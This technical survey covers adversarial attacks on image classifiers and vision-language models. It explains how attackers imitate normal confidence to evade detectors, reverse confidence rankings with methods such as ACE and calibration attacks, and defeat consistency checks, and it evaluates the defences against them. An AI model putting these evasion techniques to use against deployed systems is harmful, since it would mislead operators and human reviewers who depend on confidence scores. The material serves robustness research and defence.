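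They concluded that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. That conclusion is too broad, because the experiments cover one network and one dataset. Tramèr and colleagues point out that matching another class's logits is hard on networks trained to resist attacks, and they expected their own attack to fail on such networks. For ordinary networks, however, the two groups independently reached the same result.

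### When imitation costs too much

Defenders often reply that imitating normal confidence requires a larger, more noticeable change to the image. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) measured this effect for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table gives the average L2 change.

| κ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
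| MNIST | 1.71 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 2.32 | 2.53 |

Imitating normal confidence does require a larger change to the image, as Wen's tests of HOLMES also found. But this protects the system only if the required change exceeds what the attacker is allowed or willing to make. Zhao and colleagues set an L2 limit of 1.6 for CIFAR-10, so an attacker could raise κ from 0 to 8 and still be more than a third below that limit. In such a case, the relevant measure is the share of attacks that both change the label and escape detection within the limit, not the average size of the change.

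PGD often produces much higher confidence than the attacker needs, so the attacker can weaken the change until the confidence looks normal. Suppose PGD turns the cat photograph into a "dog" with a logit margin of 15, using the full budget of 8/255. The attacker then blends the original and attacked images pixel by pixel. As the attacked image's share grows, the dog logit's lead over its strongest rival changes continuously from −2.42 to 15, so some blend has a lead of exactly 2.42. That blend has the wrong label and a normal margin, and it differs less from the original than the PGD image does. If the lead rises linearly, 28% of the change is enough, or about 2.2/255 instead of 8/255. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along such a path.

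Tramèr and colleagues used this blending against a detector that combined a noise test with a check on how many steps were needed to change the image's label. A simple search found blends that passed both checks. These blends reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

Looking for visible changes is also a weak safeguard for photographs, and in an automatic system nobody may look at the image. *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) shows an image whose highest logit was raised from about 4 to 12 standard deviations above the average logit. The change to the image grew but stayed invisible over that range, and became much larger only beyond 12. The paper also tests several detectors that compare a network's answer with that of a deliberately imprecise copy. Most caught fewer than half of the attacks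 once the highest logit was more than 8 standard deviations above the average.

The defenders' reply is much stronger for networks trained on attacked images, because their logits change more slowly as the image changes. On such a CIFAR-10 network, Zhao and colleagues found that, within the budget of 1.6, the attack succeeded on 72% of images at κ = 0, 21% at κ = 10 and none at κ = 15 or above. A minimum margin could therefore stop many attacks on this network. The number stopped depends on the network's normal margins, since an attacker needs only a κ that is typical of untouched images. If many untouched images have margins below 10, a threshold high enough to stop most attacks would also raise many false alarms.

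### What a convincing evaluation requires

A detector's designers have to show that an attacker who knows the detector cannot evade it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers use a strong iterative attack aimed at the classifier and the detector together, test on datasets besides MNIST, and publish their code. They also recommended reporting detection rates at a stated false alarm rate, preferably 1%.

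By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences tested them against some adaptive attack, yet Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen and circumvented every one. Many of the designers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, or chosen an objective that didn't match the attacker's goal. One defence had a separate detector for each class and consulted only the detector for the predicted class. Its designers' attack raised whichever wrong class's detector score was highest, even if the classifier predicted a different class. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class and pushed the classifier towards predicting it while raising that class's detector score. At a false alarm rate of 5%, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

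More complicated attacks are not necessarily stronger. Another of the thirteen defences used a test similar to a top-k check, rejecting images whose class probabilities were far from the average for the predicted class. Attacks that minimised this distance directly were slow and failed. Altering an image so that its internal features matched those of a real image from another class worked every time on CIFAR-10, because normal features lead to normal probabilities.

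A failed attack should therefore prompt further checks. Adding steps or trying new starting points should make little difference if the search has already found the best attack, and raising the budget far enough should defeat any classifier. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious of a defence that kept nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier with ten equally common classes could be right more than 10% of the time.

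The false alarm rate must also be measured carefully. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images changed so heavily that people see only noise while the classifier keeps its original label. One detector flagged every adaptive attack, but its threshold was set on the same images used to fit it. On new, unmodified images, it raised false alarms 77% of the time. With thresholds set on separate images, none of the feature-based detectors in the study withstood an attacker who could compute gradients through them.

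A reasonable minimum test of a top-k statistic is to set the threshold on held-out untouched images and then try three attacks that use standard tools: a Carlini-Wagner attack with κ drawn from normal margins, logit matching to random images of the target class, and blending. An attack succeeds only if the same image gets a wrong label, passes the detector and stays within the budget.

### Detectors from 2026

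Papers still differ in which attacks they test. *VoteAlign* (2026) tests its detector only on attacks aimed at the classifier, and scores every detector on the same attacked images. This makes the comparison fair, but doesn't test any detector against attacks that imitate normal confidence. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, includes attacks on the classifier and detector together. Kalita and Singh argue that evidence for a detector requires tests on both standard and adaptive attacks.

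*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents one of the more demanding evaluations. Its detector uses a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained to recover the true label from attacked images. If the classifier labels an image "dog", the detector checks the probability the verifier gives to "dog". The symmetry argument doesn't apply to this detector, because the score depends on a named class and on a second network that the attacker must also fool.

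The table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the verifier, at a false alarm rate of about 5%. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and STL-10 contains pictures of ten kinds of object.

| Dataset | PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | Carlini-Wagner style, L2 budget 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% |

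Under L∞ attacks, the verifier did substantially better than MSP and three other scores when the attacker targeted each one directly, but more than half of the attacks still evaded it. The verifier was trained only on L∞ PGD attacks, and on two of the three datasets it offered almost no protection against the L2 attack.

Even the better results would be hard to use where attacks are rare. The verifier caught 43% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false-alarm rate of 5.5%. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

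## Attacks that keep the label and change the confidence

An attacker can do harm without changing any predicted label. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves loans only when its model predicts repayment with high confidence. Someone who wants to bankrupt the lender could raise the model's confidence where it wrongly predicts repayment and lower it where it does so correctly. Monitoring accuracy would not reveal this, and the changes to the inputs can be smaller than in an attack that changes the label.

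Image classifiers face the same risk wherever p1 decides which predictions a system accepts and which it sends to a person.

### Ten images

Suppose a classifier labels ten images and gets eight right. The operator accepts predictions with a p1 of at least 0.75 and has a person check the rest. An attacker who knows which two predictions are wrong changes the confidence of all ten (the numbers are invented):

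| Image | Prediction | p1 before | p1 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 4 | right | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 5 | right | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 6 | right | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 7 | right | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 9 | right | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.55 | 0.98 |

Accuracy on the ten images is 80% both before and after the attack. Before the attack, the classifier is right on all five images with the highest confidence and on three of the other five. Afterwards, it is right on three of the top five and on all of the other five. The AUROC of MSP falls from 0.94 to 0.

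The system accepts seven predictions both before and after the attack, but two of the seven are now wrong. Monitoring the average or histogram of the confidence values wouldn't reveal the attack, because the attacker has only redistributed the same ten values among the images. The person who checks the three uncertain images used to find two errors and now finds none, so an operator who judges the classifier by these checks might conclude that it has improved.

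### Reversing the ranking in one step

Galil and El-Yaniv call their method ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. It calculates how p1 changes with each pixel value and takes one step:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓp1) if the prediction is right,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓp1) if the prediction is wrong.

If the step changes the label, ACE halves ε and tries again, for up to 15 attempts. In the white-box version, the attacker takes the gradient from the target network. In the black-box version, the attacker gets only the label from the target and takes the gradient from a group of ten ResNet50 networks.

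The table gives the AURC (the average selective risk, so lower is better) for five ImageNet classifiers. A random ranking would have an AURC equal to the error rate.

| Network | No attack | Random ranking | Black-box, 1.3/255 | White-box, 0.13/255 | White-box, 1.3/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 0.070 | 0.240 | 0.437 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.069 | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.292 | 0.553 |
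| MobileNetV2 | 0.090 | 0.282 | 0.237 | 0.377 | 0.625 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.067 | 0.229 | 0.210 | 0.261 | 0.522 |
| VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.265 | 0.208 | 0.362 | 0.572 |

With white-box access, even the smaller budget made MSP worse than a random ranking on every network, and the larger budget came close to the worst possible result. In the worst case, every wrong prediction ranks above every correct one, so the selective risk is 1 up to a coverage equal to the error rate e, and e divided by the coverage beyond that. The AURC is then e·(1 − ln e), which is 0.558 for EfficientNetB0. ACE raised it to 0.553, and the network had mislabelled almost all of the fifth of images with the highest confidence.

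The black-box attack was most effective against ResNet50, probably because the ten substitutes had the same design. On the other four networks, MSP was still somewhat better than random at 1.3/255. At ten times that budget, it was worse than random on all five.

At the smallest white-box budget, the change of 0.13 steps out of 255 would be rounded away in an ordinary image file, which stores only whole steps, so an attacker would have to pass unrounded numbers to the network. At the larger budget, the average change was only about half a step after the halvings, so rounding would probably weaken that attack too.

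ACE also requires the true label of every image, which the attacker may not have. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model to guess it. An attacker who doesn't care whether the predictions are correct could raise the confidence of every approval and lower that of every refusal.

More elaborate confidence scores offered limited protection. Averaging the probabilities of five ResNet50 networks reduced the AURC from 0.269 to 0.155 at the smaller white-box budget, but only from 0.555 to 0.523 at the larger one. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that decides which images to accept. With a VGG16 design on CIFAR-10, attacking that output raised the error rate among accepted images from 0.67% to 7.7%, and attacking MSP instead raised it to 8.3%.

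### Four attacks on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, set out to make a classifier's probabilities as misleading as possible while keeping its labels. They propose four variants:

| Attack | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Underconfidence | minimises the margin, p1 − p2 |
| Overconfidence | minimises 1 − p1 |
| Maximum miscalibration | applies the underconfidence attack to right predictions and the overconfidence attack to wrong ones |
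| Random confidence | picks a random target for p1 between 1/K and 1, then moves p1 towards it |

Maximum miscalibration has the same aim as ACE. The underconfidence and overconfidence attacks don't require the true labels, because they treat every image alike.

Their main experiments use Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it improves the objective and leaves the label the same. The attacker needs the returned probabilities but no gradients. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after up to 1,000 tries per image, with a perturbation budget of about 13/255. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

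| Dataset and network | Before | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-50 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

The overconfidence attack improved the ECE of both vision transformers. On CIFAR-100, the transformer was right 93.5% of the time but its average p1 was only 0.88, which the attack raised to 0.97. The attack can still do harm because it also raises p1 for wrong predictions, which may then pass a threshold that used to reject them. When errors are rare, their higher p1 barely affects the ECE.

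Obadinma and colleagues prove that maximum miscalibration can raise the ECE to at most 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 the limit is 0.991, far above the 0.606 they reached. The objective seems a likelier cause of the shortfall than the limited number of tries, which is their explanation. Minimising p1 − p2 leads to a tie between two classes, and the search stops once the gap is below 0.01, so further tries would not lower p1 for images that had already reached a tie. If every right prediction ended with a p1 of 0.5 and every wrong one with a p1 of 1, the ECE would be 0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 1 = 0.56.

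Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For images with a p1 near 0.9 on the same network, lowering p1 by ten points took 8.5 queries on average and raising it took 36.5. Near 0.8, lowering took 6.5 and raising took 9.8. The softmax explains part of the difference. If one rival class holds all the remaining probability, the logit margin must fall by 0.81 to move p1 from 0.9 to 0.8, but rise by 2.40 to move it from 0.9 to 0.99.

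The white-box version, which uses PGD, did less damage to the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with an ECE of 0.187 under maximum miscalibration. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so this result reflects a weak search. PGD's steps often changed the label, so the researchers had to discard most of each update to prevent this.

The harm depends on which way the confidence moves. Obadinma and colleagues point out that underconfidence sends human reviewers many unnecessary cases and slows decisions, while overconfidence in a wrong label could keep a car from braking at a stop sign. They also cite user studies in which a few confidently wrong predictions damaged people's trust in a system.

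### Pushing towards equal probabilities

In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to the margin objective because a tie between two classes still leaves p1 near 0.5. Their attack aims for equal probabilities across all classes instead. It miscalibrates graph neural networks by adding or removing connections in the graph while keeping the labels.

The inverse adversarial attack does something similar for images. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, minimise

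log loss for the true class + λ · (average log loss over all K classes).

The first term favours the true class and the second favours equal probabilities. At the minimum, the true class has probability (1 + λ/K)/(1 + λ) and leads every other class by 1/(1 + λ). With ten classes and λ = 5, the true class gets 0.25 and each of the others 0.083. A higher λ would lower the confidence further, but the narrower lead would make an accidental label change more likely.

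In one example, a ResNet50 correctly labelled a photograph of a Samoyed dog with 40.1% confidence. After the attack changed pixel values by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (7.7/255), the label was still correct but the confidence was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, with the same limit, the attack lowered a ResNet18's average confidence to about 69 percentage points below its accuracy. For a VGG19, the gap was 24 points.

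The attack preserves the true label rather than the predicted one, so it can also correct an error. A VGG19 classified a mosque as a water tower with 67.2% confidence, but after the attack it classified the image correctly with 4.7% confidence. Accuracy could therefore rise even as the attack makes the confidence useless. The preprint is unfinished, and its tables comparing the attack with the underconfidence attack of Obadinma and colleagues are empty, so it is unclear which is stronger.

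### Detecting a confidence attack

Obadinma and colleagues tested three standard detectors of adversarial images. Local intrinsic dimensionality examines how an image's internal features are positioned relative to those of other images. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the image's features are from the class averages, and SpectralDefense analyses the frequencies in the image. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs against Square Attack for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

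| Detector | Ordinary attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.639 | 0.545 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.902 | 0.781 | 0.894 |
| SpectralDefense | 1.000 | 0.705 | 0.523 | 0.716 |

Two of the detectors performed close to chance on some variants, although the Mahalanobis detector kept much of its power. The white-box attacks on traffic signs were far easier to detect, and SpectralDefense still had an AUROC of 0.990 against the maximum miscalibration attack. Confidence attacks are therefore harder to detect than ordinary ones, but they are not always hard to detect.

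None of these detectors uses top-k statistics. A minimum-margin check would probably flag many images from the underconfidence attack, since the search continues until the top two classes are almost tied. But flagging them would do little good if the system sent them to a person, because the attacker wanted to create that extra work. An attacker could also stop at a more ordinary margin. The wrong predictions with raised confidence would easily pass the check.

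### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four such models on three sets of questions, with a budget of 8/255. They rejected any altered image that changed even one character of the answer. They saved the altered images with whole-number colour values so that rounding couldn't undo the attack.

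The tests covered seven confidence scores, most of them based on the models' internal features. Without an attack, the median AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the questions. Under attack, it was 0.09 or lower in all twelve combinations of model and questions, and 83 of the 84 individual results were below 0.5. The score closest to MSP is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.83 without an attack and at most 0.061 with one.

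These results are for an attacker who knows which answers are right. The researchers also tried an attacker who doesn't, and who lowers high confidence and raises low confidence. On the two of the seven scores they tested, the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. An attacker who goes only by the original confidence can do little more than reverse its ranking, which would change an AUROC of 0.78 into 0.22, so such an attacker can learn more from a score that works better without an attack.

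Khanmohammadi and colleagues then simulated a system that accepts an answer only if its confidence passes a threshold. They set the threshold so that the system accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model on yes-or-no questions, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74% to 18%. When the attack targeted the system's own score, using the threshold was worse in all twelve combinations than accepting every answer would have been.

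The attack requires the model's gradients and a separate calculation for each image. Altered images lowered the AUROC of the answer's probability by 0.44 to 0.76 on the model they were made for, but by at most 0.05 on any other model. A single pattern applied to every image did hardly more damage than random noise. Some of the changes were visible on close inspection. The study didn't test confidence measures that compare several answers to the same question.

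### What access the attacker needs

Changes made to attack one network generally have much less effect on another. The inverse adversarial attack had almost no effect on networks other than the one used to make it. Obadinma and colleagues made underconfidence images with a vision transformer and gave them to a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.104 with Square Attack and to 0.196 with PGD, compared with 0.540 when Square Attack was run directly on the ResNet-50.

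ACE's black-box results are the main exception. ACE combined the gradients of ten substitute networks, while the other studies used one, which may be why its changes transferred better. Nobody seems to have used several substitutes to attack the confidence of vision-language models, so these models may be less safe from transferred attacks than they appear.

An attacker who can submit many images and read the probabilities doesn't need a substitute model, since Square Attack often succeeded in under 100 queries. Withholding the probabilities would block Square Attack but not ACE's black-box version, which uses only the predicted label.

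### Do the margin and entropy hold up better than MSP?

These studies give little reason to think so, although they tested few of the statistics directly. Galil and El-Yaniv mainly tested MSP. Obadinma and colleagues minimise the margin in their underconfidence attack but judge the result by p1. None of the image-classifier studies reports how well the margin, the logit margin or the top-k spread separates right from wrong predictions under attack.

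The second-highest probability can't exceed 1 − p1, so the margin always lies between 2·p1 − 1 and p1. In the ten-image example, the attack leaves the two wrong predictions with p1 values of 0.99 and 0.98, so their margins are at least 0.98 and 0.96. Seven of the eight right predictions have margins of at most 0.95, and the eighth has a margin of at most 0.97. The wrong prediction therefore has the higher margin in at least 15 of the 16 pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, which gives an AUROC of at most 0.06. An attack that clearly reverses the ranking by MSP will usually reverse the ranking by margin too. The same is true of the top-k spread of probabilities at k = 2, which is half the margin.

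Galil and El-Yaniv provide some direct evidence on entropy. They ran networks 10 or 30 times per image, with different parts switched off at random, and computed the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The table gives AURCs for this entropy (30 runs) and for ordinary MSP under white-box attacks at 1.3/255.

| Network | MSP, no attack | MSP, attacked | Entropy, no attack | Entropy, attack on MSP | Entropy, attack on entropy |
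| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.090 | 0.625 | 0.095 | 0.623 | 0.588 |
| VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.572 | 0.086 | 0.503 | 0.434 |

Entropy did slightly better on VGG16, but the random switching may account for that. Entropy was still far worse than a random ranking on both networks. An attacker didn't have to know that the system used entropy, because attacking MSP did more damage here than attacking entropy.

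Some attacks may affect entropy less than MSP. With a thousand classes, if an attacker pushes a correct prediction into a 0.5 to 0.5 tie, its entropy is 0.69 nats. A wrong prediction with a p1 of 0.9 has an entropy of 1.02 nats if the other 999 classes share the rest equally. Entropy would then still rank the correct prediction as more confident, while MSP and the margin would not. But this advantage disappears if the attacker raises the wrong prediction's p1 to 0.99, which limits its entropy to 0.125 nats, or spreads the correct prediction's probability equally over all the classes instead of two.

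The choice of objective also determines which statistic looks most abnormal afterwards. With ten classes, the two ways of lowering confidence lead to these outputs:

| Result of the attack | MSP | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-way tie: 0.50, 0.50 and eight zeros | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Inverse adversarial target: 0.25 and nine at 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 2.21 |

The margin is lower for the tie, while MSP is lower and entropy is higher for the second output. An operator who records all three might notice an attack they would miss with only one, but an attacker can include all three in the objective.

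A normal logit margin doesn't guarantee that other scores are reliable either. Khanmohammadi and colleagues kept the answer's logit margin close to its original value and still pushed the AUROC of a score based on internal features below 0.5 in ten of twelve combinations. In those cases, the score ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not, but someone monitoring only the margin would have seen little change.

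## Additional checks and formal guarantees

If an attacker can set both the label and its confidence, the output alone gives a defender little evidence of an attack. The defender can run the classifier again on altered copies of the image, measure how small a change to the image would change its label, or examine the network's inner layers. The defender can also retrain the network or prove limits on what an attacker can do. All of these require extra computation, and most help only against some attacks.

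### Altered copies of the image

Kalita and Singh tested whether a prediction's stability under harmless changes reveals anything that its confidence doesn't. They made six copies of each image: one rotated by 2°, one 10% brighter, one with 10% more contrast, one with faint random noise, one slightly blurred and one compressed as a JPEG. Their consistency score is

consistency = ½·S + ½·(1 − D),

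where S is the share of copies that keep the original label and D is the average change in p1. If five of six copies of the cat photograph are still labelled "cat" and p1 changes by 0.06 on average, the score is 0.89.

The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions on untouched images, over 201 evaluations.

| Networks | Evaluations | MSP | Logit margin | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
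| Pretrained convolutional networks with a new last layer | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 |
| Pretrained transformers with a new last layer | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen mixed designs | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 |
| Groups of five last layers | 36 | 0.851 | not tested | 0.786 |

Consistency did worse than MSP in every group. In the first group, it was worse by an average of 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). The check also took 8 to 15 times as long as a single prediction. Adding S to a model that already used MSP and the margin changed its AUROC by only 0.001.

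One score based on altered copies did beat MSP on the CIFAR-10 networks, by 0.939 to 0.920, but it only tied with MSP on the thirteen mixed designs. This score averages the probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies instead of measuring how much the copies disagree.

Predictions can also be stable and wrong. On retinal scans with four possible diagnoses, a ResNet-18 was right 63% of the time, yet on average 91% of the copies kept their label. Part of the problem was that drusen, deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. The network classified only 12% of the drusen scans correctly. Averaged across all the retinal networks, correcting the logits for the difference in class frequencies raised the share of drusen scans classified correctly from 14% to 53%.

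### What a change of label requires

Kalita and Singh explain the weak results with an inequality. Suppose altering an image changes its label from class a to class b. Let m be the original logit margin, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits. Class a led class b by at least m, so b can catch up only if

Δ(b) − Δ(a) ≥ m.

The left side is at most |Δ(a)| + |Δ(b)|, and the sum of two numbers is at most √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares. Including the other classes can only make the total length of Δ greater. A change of label therefore requires

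m ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

This resembles the earlier inequality for attacks, but it uses the measured change in the logits, so it doesn't require the network's Lipschitz constant. The cat photograph has a logit margin of 1.5, so its label can't change unless the logits move by a distance of at least 1.06. Lowering "cat" by 0.75 and raising "dog" by 0.75 moves them exactly that far and produces a tie.

Whether the label stays the same thus depends on the margin, which the defender already knows, and on how far the logits move. Stability can add information only if the logits move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. To test this, Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin and compared right and wrong predictions within each group. How far the logits moved separated the two with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

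### A certificate from the same inequality

The inequality also lets the operator certify, without making altered copies of an image, that its label will stay the same under all six alterations. The operator first calculates √2·‖Δ‖ for each alteration of, say, 1,000 unlabelled images and keeps the highest value per image. For a 5% risk, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these 1,000 values. A new image receives a certificate if its logit margin exceeds the threshold.

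If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its value is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most 5%. A certified image's label can change only if the image's value exceeds the threshold, so the chance that an image is certified and its label then changes is also at most 5%.

This is weaker than guaranteeing that 95% of certified images are stable. At the 5% setting, the method certified 23% of images on average, so the guarantee allows the labels of about a fifth of those to change. In practice, only about 0.1% did, and the guarantee held in all 84 runs. The share of certified images ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10.

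The classifier was right on 98.9% of certified images and 82.6% of the others. However, the certificate is a threshold on the logit margin, so it adds no information about the image beyond that margin. It also offers no protection against attacks, because attacked images don't come from the same source as the calibration images. An attacker can get a wrong label certified by making its margin large enough.

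### Stability under noise and attack

Consistency was more useful when something had distorted the confidence. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin's. Blurring was the most informative alteration, probably because it removes some of the noise that caused the error. But combining consistency with confidence improved error detection on noisy images by only 0.002 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on other kinds of damage.

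Consistency beat MSP against PGD in all 42 runs, as predicted before the experiment. The table gives the AUROC for separating untouched from attacked images when the attacker ignores the detector.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Consistency, six copies | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Consistency, noisy copy only | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Movement of the internal features across the copies | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

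The choice of alteration matters a lot, since faint noise alone was almost useless at the larger budgets. The best score used the same six copies but measured how far the alterations moved the features that enter the last layer.

Kalita and Singh then tested the consistency check against an attacker who knows about it. This attacker adds a penalty for instability to the PGD objective, so that the altered copies also receive the wrong label with similar confidence. The weight in the table controls how strongly the search favours stability.

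| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | Detection AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

At a weight of 5, the attacker lost most of its successes by trying to evade detection. The very low AUROCs in those rows are hard to interpret, because most of the altered images had kept their labels and were more stable than before. A weight of 1 is a more serious threat, because at 8/255 the attack still succeeded 86% of the time while the AUROC fell to 0.67. The study doesn't report how many images both changed their label and passed a fixed threshold. It also tested only one objective with 20 steps, so a better search might avoid much of the trade-off between success and evasion.

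### Comparing an image with its mirror image

The 2019 detector in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* needs only one altered copy of the image, which is mirrored, slightly enlarged or given a different brightness curve. It compares the full lists of class probabilities for the original and the copy, and flags the image if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is large. Against untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks not designed to evade it, its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98.

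On ordinary ImageNet errors, the divergence scored 0.852 and MSP 0.842. The advantage is small, but it differs from the results for consistency. This may be because the divergence uses all the probabilities and so contains some of the information in the original confidence.

The next test used targeted attacks on ImageNet by an attacker who knew everything about the detector. The false alarm rate was 1%, and perturbation sizes are in units of 1/255.

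| Copy | Temperature | Attacks that got past | Average change per pixel | Largest change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mirrored, attacker unaware | not stated | 2% | 0.75 | 12 |
| Mirrored | 1 | 100% | 1.64 | 18 |
| Enlarged | 1 | 97% | 1.71 | 20 |
| Mirrored | 0.12 | 53% | 7.54 | 51 |
| Enlarged | 0.16 | 55% | 6.84 | 48 |

At the normal temperature, the informed attacker almost always succeeded with changes too small to see. Lowering the temperature stopped nearly half of the attacks and made the changes in the rest visible. According to the paper, a low temperature makes the attacker's task harder because it concentrates the comparison on the few highest-scoring classes.

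That explanation may overstate the protection. At a temperature of 0.12, a logit margin of 1 becomes 8.3, and the top class takes nearly all the probability. An attacker who gave the same wrong class a modest lead in both the image and its mirror image would therefore produce two almost identical lists. The paper tests attacks with a different objective. It also reports that informed attackers who would accept any wrong label could evade the detector without easily visible changes.

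### The distance to a change of label

Yan and Weng use the robust radius as a confidence score instead of trying a few fixed alterations. This radius is the L∞ size of the smallest change that gives the image a new label. Calculating it exactly is impractical for large networks, so they estimate it in two ways. The slower method searches along the FGSM direction for the predicted label to find the shortest step that changes that label, using up to 25 runs of the network.

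The faster method takes one tiny step in that direction and measures how much the top class's lead over each other class shrinks. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 1.5 and "fox" by 3.0, and a step of 0.01 reduces these leads to 1.2 and 2.0. At the same rates, the lead over "dog" would reach zero at a distance of 0.05 and the lead over "fox" at 0.03, so the estimated radius is 0.03.

On a CIFAR-10 network that Yan and Weng trained for this purpose, the fast estimate detected errors with an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.937 for MSP. It processed 825 images per second, while MSP processed 952. The slower method had an AUROC of 0.959 but processed only 60 images per second.

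On ImageNet the result was reversed, with the radius scoring 0.847 and MSP 0.868 on a ResNet-50 trained in the same way, although the paper states that its method outperforms other confidence scores on every dataset. MSP on an ordinary ResNet-50 also beat the radius, at 0.864. The extra search therefore doesn't reliably improve the detection of ordinary errors. For detecting attacks, a threshold on the distance to a boundary has the same weakness as the Lipschitz-margin detector: many untouched images are also close to a boundary.

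### Evidence from several layers

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check whether a network's inner layers support its final answer. For each chosen layer, the method compresses the data entering it and sorts the training images into clusters. It counts the classes in each cluster and uses the counts to convert a new image's position into rough class probabilities for that layer. The score measures how closely the probabilities from all the layers match the usual pattern for the predicted class. It falls if the output is "dog" but several earlier layers place the image among cats.

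The method needs no attacked images for training. The table gives its AUROC on CIFAR-100 against attackers who ignored it, and its results on ordinary errors.

| Images to detect | VGG16: MSP | VGG16: layers | ViT-B/16: MSP | ViT-B/16: layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary errors | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| PGD | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
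| Carlini-Wagner | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The inner layers helped most against attacks that produce high confidence, but were worse than MSP at detecting ordinary errors. The gains look smaller at a practical threshold. When the system accepted 95% of correct predictions on untouched images, 73% of successful PGD attacks went undetected on VGG16 and 53% on ViT-B/16.

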